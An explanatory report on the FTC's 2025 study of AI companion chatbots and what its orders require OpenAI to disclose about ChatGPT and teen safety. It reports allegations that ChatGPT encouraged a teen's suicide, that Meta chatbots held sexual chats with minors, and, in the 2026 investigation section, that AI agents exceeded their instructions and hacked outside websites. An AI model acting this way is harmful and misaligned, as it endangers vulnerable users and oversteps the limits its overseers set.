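# The FTC's 2025 inquiry into AI companion chatbots and OpenAI's ChatGPT

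## Why the FTC opened the study, and how such a study runs

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces federal consumer protection and competition law in the United States. On 11 September 2025 it announced orders to seven companies that offer AI chatbots to the public, asking how they measure, test and monitor the harm their chatbots may do to children and teens. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is one of the seven. The others are Alphabet (Google's parent), Character Technologies (which runs Character.AI), Meta Platforms and its subsidiary Instagram, Snap, and X.AI.

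The FTC issued the orders under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it compel a company to answer written questions about its business. It uses these orders for broad studies that have no specific law enforcement purpose, and it has described this inquiry as one. Each company must answer in a special report, a sworn document with supporting records. OpenAI's special report is not public, and the FTC has not yet published its findings.

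### What a companion chatbot is

A companion chatbot is a program that talks like a friend or confidant. It runs on a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to generate replies to what the user types. Many companion products let users pick or design a character, a profile that governs how the program behaves and talks. The FTC worries that these programs imitate human emotions and intentions well enough for some users, especially children and teens, to trust and form relationships with them.

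The FTC's orders cover ChatGPT because the study defines products by what they can do, whatever the company calls them. OpenAI offers ChatGPT as a general assistant, and people use it for homework, computer code and travel plans, but no technical boundary separates those uses from companionship. The model that explains a chemistry problem will also reply fluently to a message about loneliness. *Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak Regarding Issuance of Section 6(b) Orders* (2025) notes that chatbots can also remember earlier conversations. A confiding exchange can therefore go on for weeks, and a teenager can start one without choosing a character or opening a different product.

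### What prompted the study

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. He left no note, but he left long logs of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in a California court on 26 August, sixteen days before the FTC's announcement. *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador* (2025) opens with the case and repeats the central allegations that Adam's suicidal thinking took shape over the course of those conversations and that ChatGPT responded with encouragement and practical help shortly before his death. The suit also claims that he became psychologically dependent on the chatbot, according to Tech Policy Press' *FTC Opens Inquiry into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*. No court had tested these claims when the Commission acted.

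Meador added that the case was "not an outlier", citing a handful of press articles about other chatbots and users. The articles show that similar complaints existed, but not how common such conversations are, which a study with compulsory powers could find out.

Reports about sexual content also prompted the study, and Meta drew most of the attention. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Meta's chatbots would talk about sex with users, including minors. In August, Reuters reported on internal Meta guidance that allowed its chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". The Washington Post reported in early September that chatbots posing as celebrities had sent risqué messages to teens on a popular app. Meador cited all three reports and noted that in some cases they suggested the risks were known and not disclosed. Of the cases he and Holyoak cited,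 they tied only the Raine case to ChatGPT by name.

Holyoak publicly urged the Commission to study companion chatbots on 22 April 2025 and again on 4 June, months before the parents filed the Raine lawsuit, so the lawsuit was not the only cause of the study. It probably added urgency to an idea that already had support inside the agency. By 4 September, Bloomberg was reporting that the FTC planned to seek information about the nine largest consumer chatbots, according to PYMNTS's *FTC to Question Tech Companies About Risks Around AI-Powered Chatbots*.

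The Commission's formal reasons are more general than Meador's. The FTC's *Resolution Directing Use of Compulsory Process to Collect Information from Companies* cites media reports that "some companies" had released companions without adequately evaluating, monitoring and mitigating the risks to children. It names no company. It gives two examples of harmful output: instructions for violent, illegal or physically dangerous acts, and obscene role-play with minors. It also raises the privacy concern that a child who treats a chatbot as a trusted friend may tell it sensitive things that the company could then sell or exploit. Press reports would be weak support for a lawsuit, which the FTC may bring only when it has "reason to believe" that someone is breaking the law, but the agency doesn't have to meet that standard to open a study.

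The Commission voted 3-0 to issue the orders, though the unanimity carries less weight because President Trump had removed its two Democratic members earlier in the year. Chairman Andrew Ferguson presented the study as a way to protect children while keeping the United States ahead in AI. Holyoak's statement also addressed both aims, beginning with the administration's policy of removing regulatory barriers to AI and then turning to reports that companies' own employees might have warned them that they were doing too little to protect young users. She mainly wanted facts from the study: which age groups use the chatbots and for how long, which characters they prefer, how often sexual conversations with minors occur, and whether developers offer parental controls.

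Meador put more weight on legal responsibility. He argued that chatbots are "products like any other", whose makers must comply with consumer protection law, and he quoted the administration's AI plan on how poorly anyone understands the inner workings of advanced models. He accepted that the study had no law enforcement purpose, but wrote that the Commission should not hesitate to act if later, properly targeted inquiries showed violations. Holyoak also expected such studies to inform enforcement, so the two differed mainly in emphasis.

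The FTC also wants to know how the companies comply with the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), the US law on collecting personal data online from children under 13. An updated COPPA rule took effect on 23 June 2025. Bitdefender's *FTC Demands Answers from AI ‘Companion’ Makers on Kids’ Safety* says the rule requires opt-in parental consent for targeted advertising to these children and tightens the limits on keeping and sharing their data.

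### From resolution to public report

A 6(b) study starts with a vote by the Commission, which adopted the resolution for this one on 10 September 2025. The resolution set out the subject of the inquiry and authorised staff to use "any and all compulsory process", which covers more than 6(b) orders. It also cites the sections of the FTC Act on subpoenas and on civil investigative demands, the compulsory requests the agency uses when it suspects unfair or deceptive conduct. The Commission therefore kept those tools available, although it announced only the 6(b) orders.

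The Commission's secretary then sent the order to each company by courier, with a covering letter dated 10 September (Tabor, 2025). The letter asked the company or its lawyers to hold a call with FTC staff by 25 September to discuss the timing and format of the answers.

Beyond that request, the FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) required a company to tell staff within 14 days of receiving the order whether it had all the information needed to respond. If not, the company had to identify every question it could not fully answer and give the name and address of whoever held the missing information.

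These early talks can change what a company has to hand over. The FTC encourages recipients to propose a narrower search or response for any question, and even changes to the definitions, as long as the result still meets the agency's needs. This is sensible because a single question can cover years of complaints and internal messages. The order the FTC published is a template with a blank for the company's name, and it shows what the agency set out to ask. Because the talks are private, only the FTC and OpenAI know whether OpenAI answered all of it.

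A company that objects to the order can formally petition the Commission to limit or quash it, according to the FTC's (2025) overview of its legal powers.

The special report was due 45 days after service. If the courier delivered OpenAI's copy on 11 September, the original deadline fell on 26 October 2025, though staff could agree to other timing. A company official who prepared the report or supervised its preparation must swear to it. If an answer is incomplete, the company must give what it has and explain what is missing and why. It may withhold legally privileged documents, such as confidential advice from its lawyers, but must list each one in a log detailed enough for FTC staff to judge the privilege claim.

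Staff then analyse the answers. Every company received the same questions, with the same definitions and age bands. If the answers are good enough, staff can therefore make comparisons that outside researchers cannot, such as how long teens spend on each service or which safeguards each company considered and rejected. The order gives no completion date for the analysis.

The last step is publication, which can take the form of a report by FTC staff. Section 6(f) of the FTC Act allows the Commission to publish the parts of the information it collects that are in the public interest to disclose. Commissioners do not always agree with all of a staff report. When staff reported in January 2025 on an earlier 6(b) study of partnerships between AI developers and large technology companies, Ferguson responded with a *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, which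 Holyoak joined.

### Confidentiality and refusal

The final report may not set out OpenAI's numbers, because the FTC has promised to report confidential commercial or financial information only in aggregate or anonymous form. It could publish a combined figure for the companies, or describe the practice of an unnamed one. The promise reflects Section 6(f), which, as printed in the U.S. Code (2011), gives the FTC no authority to publish trade secrets or confidential commercial information. With only six corporate groups in the study, some anonymous figures might be easy to attribute, which could lead staff to word the report even more vaguely.

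A separate rule covers any submission that a company marks "confidential". The FTC must normally give the company ten days' notice before disclosing it, so that the company has time to object. Neither rule prevents the agency from using the answers internally. The FTC may also share confidential information with other law enforcement agencies if they give suitable assurances about protecting it.

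Enforcement against a company that refuses to answer is slower than the word "compulsory" suggests. The FTC can ask a federal court to order compliance. It can also send the company a notice of default, which starts daily penalties after a 30-day grace period. The Federal Register (2025) put the maximum penalty for failing to file a required report at $698 a day, up from $680. A full year of penalties would cost about $255,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. A court order is the more serious threat, along with the bad publicity of fighting one over child safety. Federal law also penalizes false reports, which matters more for the quality of the evidence because a company may describe its safeguards more carefully under oath than in a blog post.

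### Where the study stands

The latest public account of the study's progress is *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says* (Miller and Swift, 2026), which reports an interview Ferguson gave to the regulatory news service MLex in June 2026. He said that the companies were cooperating and that data was already arriving. He did not single out OpenAI. He spoke about eight months after the original deadline, which suggests that staff agreed to later dates or to delivery in instalments, although the FTC has not published the arrangements.

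Ferguson said that a 6(b) study usually takes about five years, but that he expected to release this one in 2027, roughly 16 to 27 months after the orders. The FTC's AI partnerships study was faster still. The agency sent those orders in January 2024, with OpenAI among the recipients, and staff published their report a year later. That study, which Bitdefender counts as the agency's first major AI inquiry, covered a small number of corporate deals. The chatbot study will probably take longer because it asks for usage figures by age, complaints, test results and internal research.

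Ferguson said the agency chose the companies selectively "because we didn't want this thing to last forever", and that he did not want to describe an industry that had changed substantially since the study began. OpenAI's special report could have this problem. Most of the order's questions cover the period from January 2022 until the company has fully complied. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, its current set of protections for younger users, in August 2026. If it had finished answering by then, the report may describe an older product, unless staff have asked for an update.

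The FTC now lists Holyoak, one of the study's earliest advocates, as a former commissioner, so she will not vote on what comes of the study.

### The separate investigation of 2026

The FTC has a second inquiry involving OpenAI, which news coverage makes easy to confuse with the chatbot study. On 30 September 2026 the agency confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over dangers to consumers. The Associated Press reported in *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) that the news followed disclosures that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had gone beyond their instructions, reached the internet and hacked outside websites. Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, reported that the investigation also covers METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.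 The investigation began in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026), most of a year after the chatbot study opened.

On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which most news reports called subpoenas. *Scoop* (Curi, 2026) broke the story the next day, citing a person familiar with the matter. Each demand was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The agency planned to make top executives testify. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). OpenAI said it would "engage constructively with the FTC" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

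Civil investigative demands serve a different purpose from the study. The FTC's consumer protection staff use them to find out whether a company has acted unfairly or deceptively, and the evidence can lead to a lawsuit. The October demands are therefore a sign that the agency is looking for possible legal violations in connection with recent safety incidents. They do not show that the companion chatbot study has become an enforcement case, or that the FTC has reached any view on ChatGPT's treatment of teens.

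Some of the paperwork may still overlap, since both inquiries ask OpenAI about its marketing, privacy practices and safeguards. The study's order lets a company that has already given the FTC the same information in another matter refer staff to the earlier answer. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI has done so.

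## What the orders require OpenAI to report about ChatGPT

The FTC's model order contains 23 numbered demands, called specifications, that a company must answer in its special report. The specifications on rules, age checks and most research have no time limit, while most of the others go back to January 2022, before ChatGPT existed. When the FTC tells a company to "describe in detail", the company must also explain each material change over the period and give its date and reason. OpenAI must therefore give the agency a history of its policies on teens as well as their current text, unless FTC staff agreed to something narrower.

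### How the definition reaches ChatGPT

The order defines an AI companion product or service as a program that uses generative AI and "can simulate human-like communication" with its user. The FTC's examples include emotional support, entertainment, and educational and professional advice, so even homework help meets the definition. OpenAI would have had trouble arguing that ChatGPT falls outside it. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that ChatGPT can offer "a supportive space for people to process what they're feeling".

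Other definitions are narrower. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026) keeps the term "companion chatbot" for products designed for relationships or emotional support, such as Replika and Character.AI, and classes ChatGPT as a general-purpose chatbot that some people use as a companion. The CHAT Act, a House bill, would cover only software whose "primary purpose" is to simulate friendship, emotional interaction or therapy, so it would probably exclude ChatGPT. The Senate's GUARD Act is broader and might include ChatGPT, because a chatbot can qualify by engaging with a user's emotional disclosures.

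The FTC had good reason to avoid a test based on purpose, which could have excluded ChatGPT, the product at the centre of the Raine case. But ChatGPT's figures will combine very different uses. An hour spent on algebra and an hour spent confiding in the chatbot both count as time on a companion product, and the FTC will need other answers to distinguish them.

### Questions about characters

Several questions assume a product like Character.AI, where users choose among many characters. ChatGPT has a default assistant, plus customised versions that users can build. The FTC wants the name of every character, the 100 most popular characters and the 25 most popular categories for each age group, but only "if applicable". It did not attach that condition to three other demands:

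- how the company designs characters and decides which to offer (specification 7(k))
- how many characters each user has interacted with (8(j))
- what instructions, filters and data shape the 25 characters most popular with each age group (11(e)).

If OpenAI treats the default assistant as its only character, every user has one character, and the number of characters per user is useless to report. The demand for instructions would reveal far more, because OpenAI would have to produce the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before the user types anything. The FTC could then see whether teens get a different one. If OpenAI answers that ChatGPT has no characters, it must still explain under 11(d) how it uses system prompts and whether that varies by age, though perhaps in less detail. The FTC's staff and OpenAI may have settled privately whether the default assistant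 counts as a character.

### Revenue and time spent

Specification 7 requires OpenAI to report monthly revenue and profit for each product, with revenue split by source and age group. OpenAI must describe any connection it has made between revenue and how much people use the product. It must also hand over its plans for making chat sessions longer or more frequent, including presentations to investors. The FTC also asks about features that "are likely to" have this effect, so OpenAI cannot omit a feature by saying it had another purpose.

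These answers would show whether OpenAI saw a financial reason to keep teens talking, and whether the company acted on it. The incentive is less obvious for a subscription than for a service that sells advertising. A subscriber who chats for three hours a day pays the same as one who chats for ten minutes, and costs more to serve. But heavy use might make people more likely to subscribe or stay subscribed, and internal analyses could show whether OpenAI thought so. Specification 3 offers a rough cross-check because it covers how many employees work on trust and safety and how many work on user engagement.

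Specification 8 requires OpenAI to report monthly figures for each of four age groups: under 13, 13 to 17, 18 to 24, and 25 or older. The figures include registered users, people who use ChatGPT without an account, subscribers, and daily and monthly active users. OpenAI must also report the median and the 75th and 95th percentiles for the number of chat sessions per day, the length of a session, and the minutes each user spends per day and per month.

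The percentiles matter because the FTC is worried about heavy users, whom an average can hide. For example, if the median teen spent 10 minutes a day on ChatGPT and the 95th percentile was 180 minutes (both invented numbers), half of teens would spend 10 minutes or less, while one in twenty would spend three hours or more. But the percentiles would not show what the heaviest users talk about, or whether they are the same teens whose conversations set off safety alerts.

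The accuracy of the age split depends on how well OpenAI knows its users' ages. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company now automatically moves anyone it estimates to be under 18 into the teen version. Before it could make such estimates, a 15-year-old who claimed to be 20 would probably have counted as a young adult, so the older figures may understate teen use. Session lengths are also hard to compare between companies, because each company uses its own definition of a chat session and only has to tell the FTC what that definition is.

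### Sexual content

Under Specification 10, OpenAI must explain how it decided whether to allow, forbid or change the frequency of sexually themed conversations, how it trained its models to handle them, and how those decisions affected what minors saw. It must also provide statistics on how common such outputs are in each age group.

Sexually themed content is the only kind of harmful content for which the FTC directly demands prevalence figures by age. The FTC doesn't define "sexually themed" or say what to count, so companies could differ on whether they report the share of messages or the share of users, and on whether they include sex education. Each company's account of how it made its decisions may be easier to compare than the numbers.

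### Testing before release and monitoring after it

Specifications 11 and 12 cover the period before a product is released. For the first version and every materially different update, OpenAI must report which harms it looked for, what metrics and thresholds it used, and the job title of whoever approved the release. It must also list every mitigation measure it considered or tested, including measures tailored to particular age groups, and explain why it rejected any of them.

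The rejected measures could be the most informative part of the special report. A company's public safety pages describe the protections it built, but the company would not normally disclose there that staff had, for example, tested a limit on very long conversations and dropped it because users disliked it. The FTC also asks how OpenAI evaluated each safeguard's effect on the user experience, and any such trade-off should appear in that answer.

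Specifications 13 and 14 cover the period after release. OpenAI must describe how it detects problems, whether through human reviewers, complaints or classifiers (programs that automatically sort text into categories). It must also report the results of any tests of its safeguards and say which safeguards it later removed. Specification 15 requires OpenAI to describe its rules and how it enforces them.

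Part of specification 15 requires OpenAI to account for every output that it has associated with a negative impact and every user message that broke a rule, giving the date, the user's age group where applicable, and what it did in response. Taken literally, this could mean millions of entries for a service of ChatGPT's size, so the requirement is a likely candidate for narrowing.

It also leads companies that monitor carefully to report more harmful outputs, because a company has to list only those that it has itself connected to harm. A long list from OpenAI would therefore not prove that ChatGPT is more dangerous than a rival chatbot with a short one. The FTC partly corrects for this by also asking about the ten most common subjects of complaint that the company does not already treat as negative impacts. That helps with frequent problems, but a rare and severe one might not reach the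 top ten.

### Age checks, complaints and warnings from staff

Specification 16 requires OpenAI to report every method of checking or estimating age that it has used or considered, its research on those methods, and its reasons for rejecting any of them. OpenAI must also explain what happens when a user's messages suggest that the user is a minor. The answers could show when the company first had a workable way to identify teens and why it did not use that method sooner. They should also include any internal accuracy tests, which are needed to tell how many teens a system misses.

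Specification 17 requires OpenAI to count complaints about ChatGPT's outputs by month, topic and age group. OpenAI must separately count complaints indicating that a user may be under 13 and those indicating that a minor has suffered or may suffer harm. It must also produce the complaints with identifying details removed.

The FTC asks for all documents about concerns that employees, agents or contractors raised over harms, safeguards or the handling of personal data. Most of its other requests are for documents "sufficient to show" a fact, which lets the company choose what to send. The FTC's definition of a document includes drafts, workplace chat messages and material on personal devices that employees used for work. This request follows up on the reports of employee warnings that Holyoak cited. Any such written warning at OpenAI should be in this material, along with the company's analysis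 and any response, unless OpenAI can claim legal privilege.

### Research, parental controls and personal data

The FTC defines research broadly to include surveys, outside studies that OpenAI has read, and A/B tests, in which a company gives different users different versions of a feature and compares the results. Under specification 19, OpenAI must report any research that found a possible relationship between ChatGPT and either a negative impact or longer or more frequent use. It must give the number and ages of the people studied, the methods, the findings and any recommendations. OpenAI would have to report an A/B test showing that a warmer tone lengthened conversations, even if nobody had called it safety research. Specifications 18 and 21 cover how OpenAI tracks and categorises behaviour, including the time of day when minors chat and the signals that trigger a review.

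Specification 20 covers settings such as parental controls, which work only for families that turn them on. OpenAI must say whether each setting is on by default and how many people in each age group have opted in. Dividing the number of teens who opted in by the number of teen users reported under specification 8 would give a rough rate of uptake. For protections that are on by default, the number of people who switched them off would be more useful, but the FTC does not specifically ask for it.

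Specification 22 requires OpenAI to list what personal data it collects, how long it keeps the data, who can see it, and what users or the parents of minors can delete. The FTC's definition of personal information includes the conversations themselves. OpenAI must also describe any summaries or inferences it draws from them. For example, if it stores a note that a teen seems depressed, the FTC should learn what that kind of note is for and who receives it.

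The FTC can compare all of this with the response to specification 9, which covers what OpenAI has told the public, including statements about risks and the information it gave app stores for age ratings. Ferguson told MLex that the companies' answers would help the agency understand what consumers expect and judge whether the companies' claims are false.

### A worked example

OpenAI has published one set of numbers close to what the FTC wants. On 27 October 2025, it estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It estimated that the same share show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some people fall into more than one category, so the percentages cannot be added.

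Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said earlier that month that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT every week, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025). A rate of 0.15% among 800 million users gives 1.2 million people a week with signs of suicidal planning or intent.

The true number could be quite different. OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement can greatly change its estimates, and that its detection system can't catch enough real cases without also raising some false alarms. If the system wrongly flagged only one user in 2,000, it would produce 400,000 false alarms, a third of the total. It also misses some real cases, which lowers the estimate. OpenAI did not give an error rate with the estimate.

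The estimate also describes what users wrote, and does not show that ChatGPT caused their distress or responded badly. In a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, OpenAI scored its new model as meeting the company's standards 91% of the time. The remaining 9% cannot be applied to the 1.2 million people, because OpenAI chose hard cases for the test and says the error rates do not represent ordinary use.

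Even a perfect version of the estimate would not answer the FTC. The 1.2 million people live all over the world, while the order counts only users who are in the United States or whom the company presumes to be there. They are also of all ages. To work out how many American teens are in this position each week, one would need three more numbers:

- how many people in the United States use ChatGPT each week
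- what share of them are 13 to 17
- what percentage of those teens show signs of suicidal planning.

Using 0.15% for the last of these would assume that teens are as likely as adults to have such conversations, and OpenAI has published nothing to support that.

Most of the FTC's usage figures are monthly, and the weekly percentage does not show the monthly total. With 1.2 million people each week, that total could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if the same people appeared every week, to about 5 million, if they were different people each week.

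The public data do not fill these gaps. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* leaves out users under 18. The company's other usage data rank countries by messages sent per person, which does not show how many users each country has. Specification 8 should give the FTC the number of American teens who use ChatGPT each month, but the FTC may not learn what percentage of them are at risk. OpenAI must hand over its assessments of how common negative impacts are, which should include the work behind the 0.15% figure, but specification 13 does not explicitly require it to divide them by age. The FTC might be able to calculate a rate for teens from the individual incidents in specification 15, if OpenAI recorded ages and the FTC's staff did not narrow that demand.

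### Disagreement over the scope

In a letter of 21 October from Senator Schiff's office (2025), Senators Adam Schiff and Alex Padilla of California urged the FTC to consider seven subjects. The orders already covered much of the list, including crisis safeguards for children, tools for parents, sexual content and designs that prolong conversations. The senators also wanted the FTC to make companies disclose the limits of their safeguards, report failures to independent bodies and face penalties for failing to protect minors. The FTC cannot impose such measures through a 6(b) study, though it can use one to gather evidence for them.

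They made one request that goes beyond the order, for combined figures on heavy users, especially teens, whom a company's own systems had flagged for self-harm and who then abruptly stopped using the service. Presumably, some of these users may have come to harm. The figures would be hard to interpret, because a teen might also stop after a parent stepped in, after getting help, or after moving to another chatbot. Investigators could still use them to decide which cases to look at more closely. The usage totals in specification 8 cannot provide these figures because they do not follow individual users over time.

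The treatment of older people drew a separate objection. In its resolution, the FTC says its interest in protecting consumers is greatest for "vulnerable populations, such as children and the elderly", but it gives the purpose of the study as protecting children online. The order follows that narrower purpose and puts everyone aged 25 or older in a single group, so the data don't distinguish a 30-year-old from an 85-year-old. Companies that use finer age ranges in their own business have to report them only for people under 25.

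In a 9 February letter from the Senate Special Committee on Aging (2026), chairman Rick Scott and senior Democrat Kirsten Gillibrand criticised these age categories. They asked the FTC to examine chatbots' effects on older adults and people with disabilities, and to consider whether chatbots have adequate protections against use in scams. They cited a 76-year-old New Jersey man, impaired by an earlier stroke, who was fatally injured on his way to meet a chatbot he believed was a real person. They asked for a briefing by 27 February, including on whether the FTC could expand the study. Schiff and Padilla had asked for one by 31 October 2025. The FTC does not appear to have published a reply to either letter, though it may have briefed the senators' staff privately.

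Ferguson told MLex that he chose few companies because he wanted a quick study. That is a reasonable argument against adding more companies, since each would bring its own negotiations and documents. It is a weaker argument against adding age groups, because the same companies could divide their usage data more finely wherever they know their adult users' ages. The study's focus on children explains the single adult group better than the need for speed does.

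Senator Gillibrand later wrote to the companies directly. In a letter of 29 July, she and Senator Mark Kelly asked OpenAI for its number of users in seven age bands, the oldest being 85 and over, and whether it tracks hospitalisations, financial losses and deaths among users (Senator Gillibrand's office, 2026). They used the FTC's definition of a companion product and set a deadline of 31 August. Their age bands have the opposite weakness to the FTC's, because they group everyone under 18 together. The letter also lacked the legal force of a 6(b) order.

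The senators sent it to nine companies, according to Senator Kelly's office in *Kelly, Gillibrand Press AI Companies to Strengthen Protections for Seniors*. Four of them (Microsoft, Anthropic, Perplexity and Luka) did not receive an FTC order. Luka makes Replika, which is designed as a companion and, according to the Congressional Research Service, has millions of monthly users. The FTC can therefore compare ChatGPT with Character.AI but not with Replika, one of the best-known products people use specifically for friendship or romance.

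## OpenAI's reply and how its teen protections work

OpenAI commented on the study when the FTC announced it and does not appear to have commented publicly since. It acknowledged that the agency had "open questions and concerns" and promised to engage constructively and respond to them directly, according to CBS News' *FTC launches inquiry into AI chatbot companions and their effects on children*. It did not object to ChatGPT's inclusion in a study of companion products.

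Character.AI also promised to work with the FTC. It defended its record by pointing to its separate version for under-18s and the disclaimers in every chat that a character is not a real person, according to *FTC launches inquiry into the great teenage chatbot companion problem* (Ortutay, 2025). Snap said its My AI chatbot was clear about its limitations and that the company wanted AI policy that supports American innovation while protecting its users. Meta declined to comment.

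OpenAI has since made much the same promise to other investigators. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a spokesperson said the company would "engage constructively" with the coalition. OpenAI used the same words in October about the FTC's subpoenas. This looks like a standard reply, and it doesn't show how fully OpenAI answered the 6(b) order. The company has published far more about its teen protections.

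### Parental controls

OpenAI launched parental controls on 29 September 2025. A parent invites the teen by email or text message, or the teen invites the parent, and the controls take effect only after the other person accepts. A parent can link to several teens, but a teen can link to only one parent. Either of them can end the link at any time, according to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, and OpenAI notifies the parent if the teen does so. The settings apply only to the linked account, so they would not cover a second account that the teen opened.

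Linking a parent's account to a teen's turns on a filter that reduces graphic content, viral challenges, extreme beauty ideals, and sexual, romantic or violent role-play. Only the parent can turn it off. The parent can also disable voice conversations, image generation and ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats, or stop OpenAI from using the teen's conversations to improve its models, according to the company's *Introducing parental controls* (2025).

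Quiet hours are times when the teen cannot use ChatGPT from the linked account. The parent chooses when they start and end, and can now set several blocks of time. Quiet hours are off by default, and most other features are on. A parent who links accounts and changes nothing else gets little beyond the filter and the safety alerts.

OpenAI has given conflicting information about whether model training is on by default for linked teens. *Parental controls in ChatGPT* listed it as off in August 2026, but OpenAI's help page listed it as on by late October. If the later page is right, OpenAI may use a linked teen's conversations to improve its models unless someone opts out.

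### What sets off an alert

OpenAI's safety alerts tell a parent that something may be seriously wrong. For self-harm, the process has four steps:

1. OpenAI's systems detect messages from a linked teen that suggest a serious risk of self-harm.
2. A small team of specially trained people reviews the case.
3. If the reviewers find signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message or phone notification, unless the parent has opted out.
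4. The parent receives a brief description of the type of concern and, where available, links to support. OpenAI does not send the conversation.

OpenAI added two more triggers for parent alerts in 2026. On 13 July it updated *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025), the Swedish edition of its launch post, to announce alerts for when it bans a linked teen's account over violent activity. In August it announced alerts about possible eating disorders, which also go through human review. These cover ordinary chats but not Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, or ChatGPT Work, which can run code and browse websites.

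The alerts are narrower than Altman (2025) promised in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* two weeks before the launch. He wrote that if a user under 18 was having suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to contact the parents and, if it couldn't reach them, would contact the authorities in case of imminent harm. The alert system reaches only parents who have linked accounts. At launch, OpenAI was still working out when to call emergency services. On its current help page, OpenAI tells parents to make that call themselves and doesn't say when it would do so. The page also doesn't give a time limit for the human review.

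### Age prediction

Age prediction is meant to protect teens whose parents never link an account, including those who gave a false birth date. OpenAI had begun the early stages of the rollout by December 2025 and announced the general rollout on 20 January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 from how long the account has existed, the times of day its owner is active, patterns of use over time and the owner's stated age. In *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, OpenAI has since listed the general topics a person discusses as another signal. It has not explained how much weight each signal gets.

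When the system can't confidently determine a user's age, OpenAI applies the teen protections. This should reduce the number of teens treated as adults, but it also restricts more adults. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) put the error rate in internal testing at about 10%, but that figure combines both kinds of mistake. In a hypothetical group of 900 adults and 100 teens, a 10% error rate would mean 100 mistakes, which could all be adults treated as teens or all be teens treated as adults.

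An adult whom the system mistakes for a teen can choose "Verify age" in the account settings. Persona, an identity-verification company, then asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. Persona gives OpenAI a date of birth or an estimated age and deletes the selfie or ID within seven days. If the check confirms that the person is an adult, OpenAI removes the teen protections. It also stops running age prediction on verified accounts.

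In January OpenAI promised that misclassified adults would "always" have a quick way to restore full access. By November its help page offered age verification at any time only to adults whom a new prediction had moved into the teen version. In other situations, the option depended on the account.

OpenAI intends ChatGPT for people aged 13 and over, but its age prediction system sorts users only into under 18 and 18 or older. OpenAI's descriptions of the system do not explain how the company would tell children under 13 from teenagers. That distinction matters to the FTC because COPPA covers only children under 13.

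### The under-18 principles and ChatGPT for Teens

Once OpenAI has identified a teen, it needs rules for how ChatGPT should treat that person. It added the under-18 principles to its Model Spec on 18 December 2025. They rest on four commitments, which OpenAI listed in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025):

- put teen safety first, even when it conflicts with other goals
- encourage offline relationships and trusted sources of help
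- treat teens as teens, without talking down to them or treating them as adults
- be transparent by setting clear expectations.

OpenAI wants ChatGPT to take extra care with self-harm, sexual or romantic role-play, graphic content, dangerous activities and substances, body image, and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. If a teen is at imminent risk, ChatGPT should urge them to contact emergency services or a crisis line. The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft of this guidance.

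The principles describe how OpenAI intends its models to behave and are not evidence of how often the models do so. OpenAI said the principles were consistent with its Teen Safety Blueprint, an earlier document on its approach to young users, and had already guided its protections for teens before they were published.

ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched on 18 August 2026, combines these rules with the earlier protections. OpenAI places users in it automatically, without a parent having to act, if they give an age from 13 to 17 or if age prediction puts them under 18. OpenAI also tightened its principles, so ChatGPT should now avoid romantic language with teens altogether, should not encourage emotional dependence, and should not imply that it has feelings or consciousness. These changes more directly address the FTC's worry about chatbots that imitate emotions than a ban on sexual role-play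 does.

Other features are meant to change how teens use the product. Break reminders encourage them to step away, and the interface regularly identifies ChatGPT as an AI. If a teen appears to be using ChatGPT to avoid doing an assignment, it can suggest study mode, which works through the problem with guiding questions. Teens or parents can also schedule study hours, during which new chats start in study mode. Unlike quiet hours, study hours do not block access to ChatGPT.

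OpenAI says it wants to support real-world relationships and does not aim to hold people's attention. The Decoder reported on a leaked strategy paper from January 2025 that described "interactions with real people" as competition for ChatGPT. One leaked phrase can't establish how OpenAI designed the product, but the internal plans the FTC demands in specification 7 should be better evidence.

Common Sense Media, a child-safety group that had called the parental controls "a good starting point", found failures in five areas when it tested ChatGPT for Teens, according to *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026).

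### When conversations run long

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published the day the Raine family sued, that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its own rules. This weakness affects users of every age, and it is a serious problem for a product that teens may confide in, because the most attached users are likely to have some of the longest conversations.

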